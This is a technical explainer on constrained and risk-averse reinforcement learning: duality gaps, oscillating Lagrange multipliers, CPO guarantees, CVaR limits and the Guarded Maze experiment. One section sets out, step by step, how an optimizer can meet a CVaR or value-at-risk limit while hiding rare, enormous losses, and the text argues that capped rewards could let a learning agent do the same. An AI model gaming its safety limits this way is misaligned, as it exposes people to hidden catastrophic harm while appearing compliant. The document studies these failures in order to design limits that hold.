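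Part of the trouble is again that counting accidents ignores their size. In the 12.65 mixture, two-thirds of the accidents are bold's losses of 200. If the cost were the amount lost, bold's average cost would be 4 and careful's 0.2. With a budget of 0.2, careful would be the best policy in both versions of the example. The multiplier would also be much easier to set. When the cost counts accidents, careful is the best response to multipliers between 590 and 970, a factor of 1.6. When the cost measures damage, careful is the best response in the original example to multipliers between about 1.6 and 48.5, a factor of about 31. Measuring damage brings back the question of how many units an injury is worth, but a rough answer may be enough when the usable range is this wide.

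### When the two problems have the same value

For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that a policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best return available within the budget, because the Lagrangian adds no net penalty to a policy that stays within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and that best return. With d = 0.015, D(λ) is 15.6 at λ = 0, 12.65 at λ = 590 and 14.55 at λ = 970. Its minimum is 12.65, the same as the coin toss's return, so the gap is zero. If the agent had to choose one of the three policies outright, its best return within the budget would be careful's 9.7, and the gap would be 2.95.

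Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no gap, under suitable conditions, for problems with a countable number of states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extended the result to continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles and motor forces of a robot. They require that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget, which is known as Slater's condition. In the example, idling satisfies it for any budget above zero. The proof works as follows:

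- Describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action.
- Average return and average cost are both linear in this measure, because each is a sum of the time shares multiplied by the rewards or costs.
- Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy. Mixing two policies therefore gives a return and a cost exactly in between.
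- It follows that the best return, plotted against the budget, has no dents. A standard theorem then says that the gap is zero.

This is striking because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a duality gap. Ramirez and colleagues' objection that a fixed weight can't reach a solution in a dent doesn't apply to the value of a CMDP, since mixtures of policies fill in every dent. In the example above, a mixture of bold and idle filled the dent.

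Neural networks can represent only some policies, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss from using one. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, it can match the occupation measure to within ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1, where the maximum distance between two measures is 2. With ε = 0.01 it is 1, which is a weak guarantee. The bound also covers only what the network can represent, and training may still fail to find it.

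A zero gap is even weaker evidence that the policies used during training are safe. At λ = 590, bold and careful both reach the highest value of the Lagrangian, 12.65 (for bold, 15.6 − 590 × 0.005), although bold breaks the budget. The correct multiplier therefore isn't enough to determine which policy to use. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only one still does well once the opponent can adapt.

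*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers behind the 2019 proof, illustrates this problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. If it chooses by coin toss at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem. Now suppose the robot earns 1 per step at the base and λ per step in either region. If λ is below 1, it does best by shuttling between the base and a region, and may never visit the other. If λ is above 1, it does best by staying in one region forever. At λ = 1 every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor the behavior the designer wanted.

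They prove that alternating the two updates forever works in a limited sense. The long-run average of the agent's behaviour satisfies the constraints with probability one, and its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step's score can differ from its required average. However, if the process is stopped at some step, the current policy is not guaranteed to be nearly optimal. They therefore make λ an input to the policy and keep updating λ after deployment, so that the agent goes on switching between behaviours.

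This method has two practical difficulties when accidents are rare. First, λ adjusts slowly. If each episode counts as one step, B is close to 1 in the example, so guaranteeing a return within 0.1 of the best requires an η of about 0.2. Under the bold policy, λ then rises by about 0.001 per episode and takes roughly 590,000 episodes to go from zero to 590. Second, λ falls by ηd after every episode without an accident, so a deployed agent would become bolder the longer it went without one.

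### Why the multiplier overshoots

A larger step size shortens the wait but creates a new problem. Suppose the agent always finds the best response to the current λ and knows its accident rate exactly. With d = 0.015 and η = 1,000, λ rises from zero by 5 per update, so the agent follows the bold policy for 118 updates before the careful one becomes attractive. If each update takes 100 episodes, the agent has about 236 accidents in that time, compared with the 177 the budget allows. After that, λ stays near 590 and the agent alternates between the two policies.

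With η = 100,000, λ goes from 0 to 500 to 1,000 while the agent plays bold twice. At 1,000 the best response is to idle, which uses none of the budget and sends λ back to zero. The agent then repeats bold, bold, idle forever. Its accident rate averages 0.0133, which is within the budget, but it is reckless two-thirds of the time and timid the rest, and it never plays the careful policy.

Smaller steps avoid those jumps, but λ can still overshoot because a neural network changes its policy gradually. Let x be the policy's expected cost, and suppose that each extra unit of cost earns 590 in return. The policy drifts towards more cost while λ is below 590 and towards less cost while λ is above it. In continuous time,

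dx/dt = k(590 − λ) and dλ/dt = η(x − d),

where k is the speed at which the policy learns. If training starts with the cost at the budget and λ at zero, the solution is a permanent oscillation:

| Point in the cycle | Expected cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At the budget, rising | 0 |
| One quarter | Highest | 590 |
| One half | At the budget, falling | 1,180 (highest) |
| Three quarters | Lowest | 590 |
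| End | At the budget, rising | 0 |

λ is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the budget. It peaks at the moment when the cost gets back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked. By then the price is twice what it should be, and it pushes the policy well below the budget. A price of 1,180 is also above 970, the level at which idling became the best response in the three-policy example. Over a full cycle, the average cost is exactly d, so a report of the average would show perfect compliance even though the policy was over budget for half of training.

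*Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) analysed these dynamics for neural networks long before anyone used them in deep reinforcement learning. It combined the two equations into one that describes a mass on a spring, with friction that comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the example above both are straight lines, so there is no friction and the oscillation never dies out. Platt and Barr observed undamped oscillation in a decoding problem with a linear objective. They also found that strengthening the constraint makes the oscillation faster and convergence slower. They fixed the oscillation by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. This adds friction without moving the solution, since the penalty is zero when the constraint holds. In the decoding problem, penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 were enough.

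Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier update is an integral controller, meaning one that responds to accumulated error. In their example of a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They reduce these oscillations by making λ also respond to the current violation and its trend. They also note that convergence proofs for these methods have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may exceed the cost limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

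Achiam and colleagues argue that starting with a high multiplier isn't a reliable solution, because the correct multiplier can change during training. A starting value of 1,000 kept their simplest robot within the limit, but it could also substantially reduce the return. Their simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Breaking the limit then became much more rewarding, and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough to prevent a spike above the limit.

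### The guarantee of constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, calculates a fresh multiplier at every update, so past violations don't accumulate. An update has these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward, or cost, it leads to than the policy's average from that state.
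2. Among policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the budget. "Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, is at most κ.
3. If no nearby policy is within the budget, ignore the reward and take the step that reduces the cost most.
4. Shorten the step if necessary until the sampled data confirm that the estimated cost is acceptable.

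The difficulty is that the data come from states the old policy visited, while the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is limited by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If the second step has a solution, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2κ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. This applies to every update, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian method promises compliance only when training has converged.

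However, the allowance can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. Bringing the permitted excess below 1 would require a κ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit in theory, but they expected its steps to be too small and chose CPO as a compromise. The practical algorithm replaces the exact calculation with linear and quadratic approximations, so even the looser bound doesn't strictly apply to it. The theory gives a good reason to take small steps, but experiments are needed to show that a particular CPO agent stays near its budget.

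To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. This makes the agent more cautious than the stated budget requires. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that Safety Gym showed him the limits of CPO and led him to improve the ordinary multiplier method instead.

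CPO also limits only the average cost. Even with no approximation error, it would allow the mixture of bold and careful at d = 0.015, and the mixture of bold and idle when bold's reward is 30.

### Limits on something other than the average

A designer can instead limit how often an episode goes over the budget, how bad the worst episodes are, or the cost of every episode. The table compares four policies whose costs vary in size. CVaR here is the average of the highest 5% of costs, and each column heading gives the limit.

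| Cost per episode | Average (20) | Chance of exceeding 20 (5%) | CVaR at 5% (20) | Average excess over 20 (1) | Highest cost (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10%, fails | 100, fails | 8, fails | 100, fails |
| 10,000 in 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 200, fails | about 10, fails | 10,000, fails |
| 10,000 in 0.01%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 20 | about 1 | 10,000, fails |

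All four satisfy the limit on average cost, which rules out a gamble only if its probability times its cost is too large.

A limit on the probability of a violation rules out frequent overruns, like the second policy's. But both policies that risk a cost of 10,000 satisfy it, because it ignores the size of a violation. It also gives the agent no reason to be careful once an episode's cost has exceeded 20, since any further cost in that episode doesn't add another violation. The limit can also be needlessly strict. A policy that costs 21 in 6% of episodes and nothing in the rest fails, although its overruns are barely over the budget and its average cost is 1.26. An agent might have to give up a lot of return to avoid overruns that do no real harm.

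A CVaR limit accounts for the size of losses, so it rules out the policy that risks 10,000 once in 1,000 episodes. It still allows the same loss once in 10,000 episodes. The added caution applies to ordinary bad episodes. The policy with a cost of 21 in 6% of episodes fails here too, with a CVaR of 21. CVaR adds nothing new for a simple count of rare accidents, because if fewer than 5% of episodes have any cost, the CVaR at 5% is the average cost multiplied by 20. Limiting the CVaR of the accident count to 0.2 would then be the same as allowing one accident in 100 episodes, and the agent could still use that allowance for bold's large losses.

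Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. This limit allows the policy with frequent overruns of 1, whose average excess is 0.06, and rules out the gamble that costs 10,000 once in 1,000 episodes. They compared it with a limit on average cost in a simulated task where a car-like robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. The agent with the limit on average cost kept its mean just below the budget, but individual episodes often went over, sometimes to more than double the budget. Limiting the excess made large overruns rarer and lowered the return relatively little.

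These limits depend on an episode's total cost, so the agent generally has to remember the cost it has accumulated so far, just as an agent with a static CVaR objective has to remember its past rewards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add the running totals of reward and cost to the state. The excess then becomes an ordinary expectation, and they train the agent with a Lagrange multiplier. Because the excess is still averaged, a policy can meet the limit despite a small enough chance of catastrophe.

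Another way to use the running cost is to subtract it from the budget and forbid any action whose expected future cost is more than what remains. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, explain that this can enforce the limit when actions have predictable results but fails when the results are random. For example, with a budget of 0.01, an agent can start with the careful policy, whose expected cost is 0.01. If it then has an accident, its remaining budget is −0.99, and even idling is over the limit. They therefore track a different quantity, which they show can keep the average cost within the budget in a random environment. Their method needs no multiplier, so it avoids the oscillation, but it doesn't limit the cost of each episode.

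Only a limit on every episode rules out all four kinds of overrun, including the least likely. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. In theory, the method gives zero probability to every recorded trajectory that exceeds the budget and favours those with high returns among the rest. A solution is certain to exist if at least a share e^(−m) of the recorded behaviour is within the budget, where m is the largest divergence from that behaviour that the designer allows. This share is about 37% for m = 1 and 5% for m = 3.

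In a random environment, however, the agent doesn't fully control the outcomes of its actions. If the method deletes the 2% of bold's recorded episodes that ended in an accident, the remaining 98% all returned 20 at no cost, and bold looks like the best and safest policy. When the agent plays bold, it still has an accident in 2% of episodes. The limit on divergence does little to prevent this, because deleting 2% of the episodes produces a divergence of only about 0.02. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their reformulation is exact only in deterministic environments, and prove a bound on the error in other environments.

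A limit that actually holds in every episode can make the agent extremely cautious. If the limit is zero accidents, only the idle policy complies, as under a budget of zero. If the limit is one accident per episode, all three policies comply and the agent will choose the bold one. No whole-number limit leads the agent to choose the careful policy.

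## Proofs that an optimizer can defeat a risk limit

A risk limit can fail even when the optimizer is given every true probability and never breaks the limit. The simplest case is a limit on value at risk, the α-quantile of returns. The bold policy's accident has a 2% probability, so it doesn't affect the policy's 5% quantile. A rule requiring a value at risk of at least 15 would therefore accept the bold policy, whose value at risk is 20, and reject the careful policy, whose value at risk is 10.

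An operator can also hide risks by checking them separately. Suppose a warehouse runs three bold robots whose accidents are independent. Each has a value at risk of 20 on its own, but the chance that at least one has an accident is 5.9%, so the 5% quantile of their combined return is −160. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) discusses earlier work on how financial firms weaken their risk limits in the same way, by splitting up a position.

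A limit on value at risk can make the worst losses larger. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, recount a result by Basak and Shapiro about an ordinary risk-averse trader. To meet the limit, the trader reduces losses in some market conditions and pays for this by accepting larger losses in the conditions that were already the worst.

CVaR, or expected shortfall, does reflect the size of those losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, endorsed it in 2012 and 2013. Armstrong and Brigo proved that some traders can defeat a limit on expected shortfall as well.

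### Traders who barely feel large losses

A utility function describes how much a person cares about each possible gain or loss. Economists usually assume that it is concave, so that each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky observed something different, an S-shaped function that is concave for gains but convex for losses. A standard example is

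u(x) = x^γ for gains and u(x) = −λ(−x)^γ for losses,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and λ is positive. With γ = ½ and λ = 2, a loss of 100 has a utility of −20 and a loss of 10,000 has a utility of −200. The second loss is 100 times as large but hurts only ten times as much.

Such preferences needn't be irrational. Armstrong and Brigo note that a trader who bankrupts a bank personally loses only a job and perhaps a reputation. The shareholders of a limited company can't lose more than they invested. Their proof requires only that, for large enough losses, disutility grows more slowly than the loss, roughly like a power of the loss with an exponent below one. A utility that stops falling beyond some loss meets this condition.

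### Making the loss rarer and larger

Suppose the trader must keep the 5% CVaR at zero or above and wants to gain 20 almost all the time. The trader can choose a payoff that loses a large amount in a market crash and gains 20 otherwise. The four payoffs below all have a CVaR of exactly zero and an average of 19. The utilities use the function above, and the last column is the average squared loss.

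| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 5% CVaR | Trader's utility | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0 | 4.25 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 0 | 4.41 | 960 |
| 0.01% | 9,980 | 0 | 4.45 | 9,960 |
| 0.001% | 99,980 | 0 | 4.47 | 99,960 |

In the last row, the trader's utility is almost 4.47, the utility of a guaranteed 20. The limit hasn't reduced the danger to the bank, since the possible loss is now about 5,000 times the ordinary gain.

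The trader also has a budget, so someone must be willing to take the other side. Investors dislike crashes, so they pay more for protection than its average payout. Suppose a crash has a probability of 0.1%, but the market prices protection as if the probability were 2.5%. Ignoring interest, the payoff in the second row costs 0.975 × 20 − 0.025 × 980 = −5, so the trader receives 5 for accepting a position that nearly always gains another 20.

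The full strategy works as follows:

1. Choose how much to gain in ordinary conditions.
2. Find the crash for which the market charges the most relative to its probability.
3. Sell protection against that crash, up to the largest loss that the CVaR limit allows.
4. If the income doesn't pay for the chosen gain, switch to a rarer crash with a higher price relative to its probability, and increase the loss so that the CVaR stays at the limit.

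For a CVaR limit of zero, the position costs G(1 − mα), where G is the ordinary gain and m is the price of protection divided by its average payout. When m exceeds 1/α (20 at the 5% level), the cost is negative for every G. The adversary in the worst-case version of CVaR can make an outcome at most 1/α times as likely, but this market prices the crash as if it were 25 times as likely.

Armstrong and Brigo's theorem states that the highest utility the trader can approach is the same with or without the limit. Because a value-at-risk limit at the same level is weaker, it fails too. Besides the condition on the trader's utility, the theorem assumes that:

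- the market is complete, meaning that the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price;
- the trader can always split an event into less likely ones;
- the price of protection relative to its probability rises without bound in the worst conditions.

The Black-Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, meets these assumptions whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. But the trades required can be unrealistic. Suppose the stock has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, meaning its expected return above the interest rate is 0.4 times its volatility. With one-year options and α = 5%, the crashes the market prices at more than 20 times their probability have a combined chance of less than one in ten trillion. To make an arbitrarily large gain under a zero limit, the trader would have to promise to pay more than a trillion times that gain in such a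 crash, which nobody could collect. Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealization and expect the harm in real markets to be severe but not infinite. They argue that risk managers who rely on expected shortfall should explain which features of real markets make their limits work.

### Which risk measures are ineffective

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, extended the argument to incomplete markets and a larger class of measures. Coherent risk measures, such as expected shortfall, satisfy a set of axioms, including that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks and that doubling a position doubles its risk. They call a limit ineffective if a trader who ignores losses and cares only about the average size of gains can make that average as large as desired on any budget, even a negative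 one. This trader is their worst case, so an ineffective limit might still restrain a less aggressive one.

They prove that a limit based on a coherent measure ρ is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage, which is a position with zero or negative cost, zero or negative risk according to ρ, and some chance of a gain. The payoff that earned the trader 5 is an example. Adding one copy of it, or a million, to any permitted portfolio raises neither the cost nor the measured risk.

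The doubling axiom therefore causes the problem. For example, a rule that the 5% CVaR must be at least zero allows the careful policy, which scores 4, and also the same policy with every stake multiplied by 1,000, which scores 4,000 and loses 20,000 in an accident. The problem arises even with ordinary preferences. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, study an investor who maximizes average return under a risk limit, as a constrained reinforcement-learning agent does. They report that no measure with the doubling property can rule out ρ-arbitrage in every market unless it is as strict as the worst case, a standard they consider infeasible in practice. In the example, the worst-case rule selects the idle policy.

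How often the problem arises depends on which assets the trader can buy. If all assets have normally distributed returns, the trader can choose a portfolio's average return and spread but can't add a rare, enormous loss. Armstrong and Brigo calculate that defeating a limit on expected shortfall at the 1% level would then require an expected excess return of at least 2.665 times its standard deviation, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less.

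Options make a risk limit much easier to defeat. Armstrong and Brigo searched for ρ-arbitrage among options on the S&P 500 share index, using actual buying and selling prices from five days in February 2014. With a probability model fitted to past returns, they found portfolios that defeated expected shortfall at levels of 0.4% or lower on every day. With a second model, fitted to the option prices, the levels were below 0.01%. Under either model, a limit at the 1% level would have been ineffective on all five days.

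These results are less certain than the theorems. Two runs of the first model disagreed for some days, and at the 0.01% level only 100 of its million simulated outcomes are in the tail. A model that underestimates crashes will also make protection look overpriced, so some of these portfolios may have looked like bargains only because the model was wrong. Such portfolios are still a problem for a risk manager who uses the same model to set the limit.

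### Limits that do bind

A limit on the final result leaves the trader free to do anything before then. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies continuously. The trader divides money between a stock and cash. At every moment, the risk manager estimates the expected shortfall over a short window, assuming the amount in the stock stays the same, and requires this shortfall to be at most R.

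This limit restrains the trader exactly when the absolute value of the stock's Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. With an interest rate of zero, the threshold is E(α)/√Δ, where Δ is the length of the window in years and E(α) is the expected shortfall of a standard normal variable, about 2.06 at the 5% level. The threshold is about 33 for a one-day window and 2.06 for a one-year window. The stock in the paper's numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, so even a limit with a one-year window would restrain the trader.

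Below the threshold, a larger holding always has a larger measured risk, so every value of R caps the holding. This cap defeats the earlier strategy because reproducing a rare, enormous loss through ordinary trading can require huge stock holdings shortly before the deadline. Above the threshold, the expected profit from a larger holding outweighs its tail losses, so no value of R can stop the trader from buying more.

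But a limit that binds can still be too loose. In one example, the trader has S-shaped preferences and the manager is risk-averse. As the limit R rises from zero, the manager benefits slightly because the trader invests a little in a profitable stock. Once R passes about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would be better off if the trader did nothing. The trader's optimal strategy also takes the largest permitted position whenever the portfolio is at a loss. A very small R almost forbids investing, so the manager still has to choose between a timid trader and a reckless one.

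The result also reverses if the trader can buy derivatives, such as options. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can then hold a derivative that comfortably meets the limit and, if the market moves against it, exchange it for another that also meets the limit. With probability one, the trader needs only finitely many exchanges. Continuous checking therefore works when it limits the size of the bet, but fails when the trader can keep choosing bets whose dangers aren't captured by the risk measure.

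A limit based on a concave utility function works against both kinds of trader. For example, the manager can limit the average squared loss. In the table of payoffs, that average rises from 64 to nearly 100,000 as the loss becomes rarer, so a limit of 100 would allow only the first row. Armstrong and Brigo prove that such limits work in any market with finitely many basic assets and linear prices, unless it contains a true arbitrage, which is a chance of profit with no possible loss. The penalty only has to grow faster than the loss, for example as the loss raised to the power 1.1.

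That minimum may be too weak in practice. If the penalty is the loss raised to the power 1.1, the average penalty rises only from 1.2 to 3.2 between the first and last rows, although the loss becomes about 1,250 times as large. The theorem guarantees that the limit eventually stops the trader, but the manager still has to choose a power and a limit that do so soon enough.

Herdegen and Khan propose a modified measure, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which they describe as no harder to compute than the original. It satisfies a condition they call strong sensitivity to large losses, which means that any position that can lose money has positive risk once the investor makes it large enough. A risk limit that meets this condition would eventually reject the careful policy as its stakes grew. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) develops the condition for utility functions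 as well as risk measures.

### From traders to learning agents

The theorems describe what a perfect optimizer can do in an ideal market, and a trained agent may not find the same strategies. The closest experiments involve deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to trade to offset the risk of a sold option. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on 400,000 simulated price paths, using CVaR at different risk levels as the objective, and compared their stock holdings with those of delta hedging, a standard rule based on how sensitive the option's price is to the stock's.

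When the network minimized the worst 5%, 10% or 15% of hedging errors, its holdings closely followed delta hedging, the standard rule, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. When the objective covered the worst 50% or more, the correlation was −0.27, and the networks had mostly stopped hedging and were speculating. Their trades earned about 1.37 more on average than delta hedging, on an option priced at 3.16, but had a small chance of extreme losses. François and colleagues did not test any levels between 15% and 50%, so the change happens somewhere in that range.

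*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) likewise found no sign of speculation in agents that minimized the worst 5% of errors. These results count against the idea that optimizing CVaR always produces hidden gambles. But the agents in both experiments bore their losses in full, so neither experiment tested the case in Armstrong and Brigo's first result, where the agent's own losses are capped.

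Capped losses would cause similar trouble in reinforcement learning, although this is an inference, not a finding. A designer could introduce a cap by clipping rewards to a fixed range to make training more stable. Ending the episode at the first failure can have the same effect. If a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 per metre and the episode ends when it collides with something, a collision after 15 metres gives a return of 15, regardless of what or whom the robot hit.

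Suppose that the program records no loss greater than 20 in the original example:

| | Bold, true losses | Bold, capped losses | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 15.6 | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| 5% CVaR | −68 | 4 | 4 |
| Average squared loss | 800 | 8 | 4 |

The cap raises bold's 5% CVaR from −68 to 4, the same as careful's. An agent that maximizes average return while keeping CVaR at zero or above would now switch from careful to bold. An agent that maximizes CVaR itself would be indifferent at 5% and choose bold at every higher α, whereas with the true losses it chose bold only when α was above 41%. The accident is unchanged, but a loss of 200 is now recorded the same way as a loss of 20.

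A separate, uncapped measure of loss would fix this example, because bold's true CVaR of −68 breaks the limit. To get around the limit, the agent would then need a policy with a rarer, larger loss, like the trader's. Many tasks probably offer few such policies, and a robot can't usually multiply its stakes indefinitely. The danger seems greater for an agent that can choose its own speed, place financial bets or run many copies of a task. An agent might also choose such a policy without exploiting anything, because it may never learn that the loss exists. An accident with a probability of one in 100,000 per episode has only about a 10% chance of happening at all in 10,000 training episodes.

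Both replies should carry over under similar conditions. Rechecking the limit at every step could restrict how much the agent risks in one action, but it would miss harm that appears only after the window ends. The average squared losses of the bold and careful policies differ by a factor of 200, so a budget for that average would separate them, although the agent could still randomize between policies to use up the budget. If losses are capped, the factor falls to two, and both policies would fit within a budget of 10.

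## Experiments with risk-averse objectives in small simulated tasks

The theorems about defeating a risk limit apply to a perfect optimizer. A real agent learns by trial and error, and one trained on CVaR can get stuck at a timid policy even after it has come across a better one. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) built a small maze where this happens and explained why in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

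### The Guarded Maze

The maze is eight units wide and eight high. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves one unit at a time, with a small random error in each step. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard imposes a random penalty, 32 points on average, and the agent doesn't know in advance whether it will receive one. A longer route avoids the zone.

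Crossing the zone incurs an average penalty of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, which is less than the penalty for the long route's extra steps, so the short route has the higher average return. Its bad episodes are much worse, though. The penalties follow an exponential distribution, and the worst 5% of crossings have penalties above 32 ln 4, or about 44, with an average of about 76. The maze therefore offers a bold policy (the short route), a careful one (the long route) and an idle one (going to neither the guard nor the target).

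Greenberg and colleagues trained each of their policy gradient agents for 250 updates of 400 episodes, with α = 5% for the risk-averse ones. They also tried agents that learn the whole distribution of returns.

| Agent | Average return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, maximizing the average | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional, maximizing the average | 3 | −73 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
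| Distributional, using CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional, using CVaR during training too | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' improved CVaR agent | 2 | −7 |

CVaR ranks the three policies sensibly, with the long route at −7, idling at −32 and the short route at −63. But the standard CVaR agent, which uses the policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues, learned to idle. It scored 34 points below the long route on average return and 25 points below it on CVaR, which it was supposed to maximize.

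The agent had plenty of good episodes, but the method uses only the worst 20 in each batch of 400. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and by around the 15th update up to half of its episodes took the long route, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. After about ten updates, the worst 20 in most batches were all episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target, and each of these returned exactly −32.

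At that point learning stopped, because the standard update is zero when the worst returns are all equal. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the later changes in the policy to the training algorithm's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target. The final policy avoids the guarded zone much as the improved agent's does, but it never learned where to go in the upper part of the maze.

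### Why more data doesn't help

Greenberg and colleagues call this failure blindness to success, and they prove that it can be almost impossible to escape. Their theorem concerns a policy with a β-tail barrier, meaning that the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. If β is larger than α, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each of the N episodes in a batch has a probability of at least β of getting the barrier return. On average, at most a fraction 1 − β of the batch does better.
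2. The update can differ from zero only if the quantile estimated from the batch is above the barrier. For this to happen, at least a fraction 1 − α of the batch has to do better than the barrier return.
3. That fraction would have to exceed its average by at least β − α. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from its expected value, limits the probability of this to exp(−2N(β − α)²).
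4. If it doesn't happen, the update is zero, the policy stays the same, and the next batch comes from the same distribution.
5. Over n updates, the probability of escaping at least once is therefore at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, an average of about 100 episodes in a batch hit the barrier. The agent gets a signal only if fewer than 20 do, which has a probability of at most e⁻³², or about one in 80 trillion. Even over a million updates, the probability of escaping is below one in 10 million. The barrier in the Guarded Maze was much wider, at about 90%.

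Larger batches make the problem worse because N appears in the exponent. A small batch might, by luck, contain few enough failures to produce an update. A large batch estimates the quantile more accurately, and with an accurate estimate the update is zero.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the barrier is only slightly wider than α. With β = 10% and the other values unchanged, the bound on the probability of escaping in a single update is 14%, so over eight updates the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The theorem also requires exact ties between returns. If some returns are lower than the rest, the agent can still learn to avoid those, although it will rarely see its successes. Exact ties are likely in tasks with discrete rewards, such as a maze where every failed episode gets the same score.

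The distributional agents in the table show that the problem isn't specific to policy gradients. These agents use good episodes to estimate the distribution of returns. But the CVaR version chooses its actions by the lowest returns and learns the distribution that results from those choices, so it can still miss a good route. The version that applied CVaR only after training did worse in the tail, probably because it had learned the returns that follow when later actions maximize the average, but then chose those actions by CVaR.

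### Starting bold and practising on bad days

The remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose has two parts. The first is to start with α = 1, which is ordinary training on the average, and tighten it gradually. At update m out of M, the agent uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8M)).

In the maze, α′ falls from 52.5% at update 100 to 5% at update 200, and the last 50 updates train the agent on the real objective. While α′ is high, the agent learns from most of its episodes, including the successful ones.

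The second part makes difficult conditions more common. The designer chooses which features of the simulator a sampler may change, here the probability of a guard and the average charge. The sampler fits new values to the conditions in the episodes with the worst returns, then uses these values to generate most of the next batch. It isn't programmed in advance to treat a high charge as bad. Each episode is weighted by the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler, which corrects for the oversampling. For example, if the sampler raised the guard's probability from 20% to 60% and left the charges alone, an episode with a guard would count for a third and one without a guard would count double.

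A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent improves. They did change in the maze, where the sampler first generated high charges. Once the agent avoided the guard, the charges no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back towards the original values.

Greenberg and colleagues also prove that if the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the estimated gradient would fall to at most α times its usual value. At α = 5%, the variance would fall at least twentyfold, which would make up for the data the standard method throws away. Their sampler can only approximate that distribution, so the gain is smaller in practice.

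Neither part works alone in the maze:

- With only the sampler, the agent is as blind as the standard one, because it still learns only from the worst 5%.
- With only the gradual tightening, the agent sees the long route but learns the short one, since it begins by maximizing something close to the average. Later, as α′ falls, it may learn to avoid the short route, but by then it no longer tries the long one.

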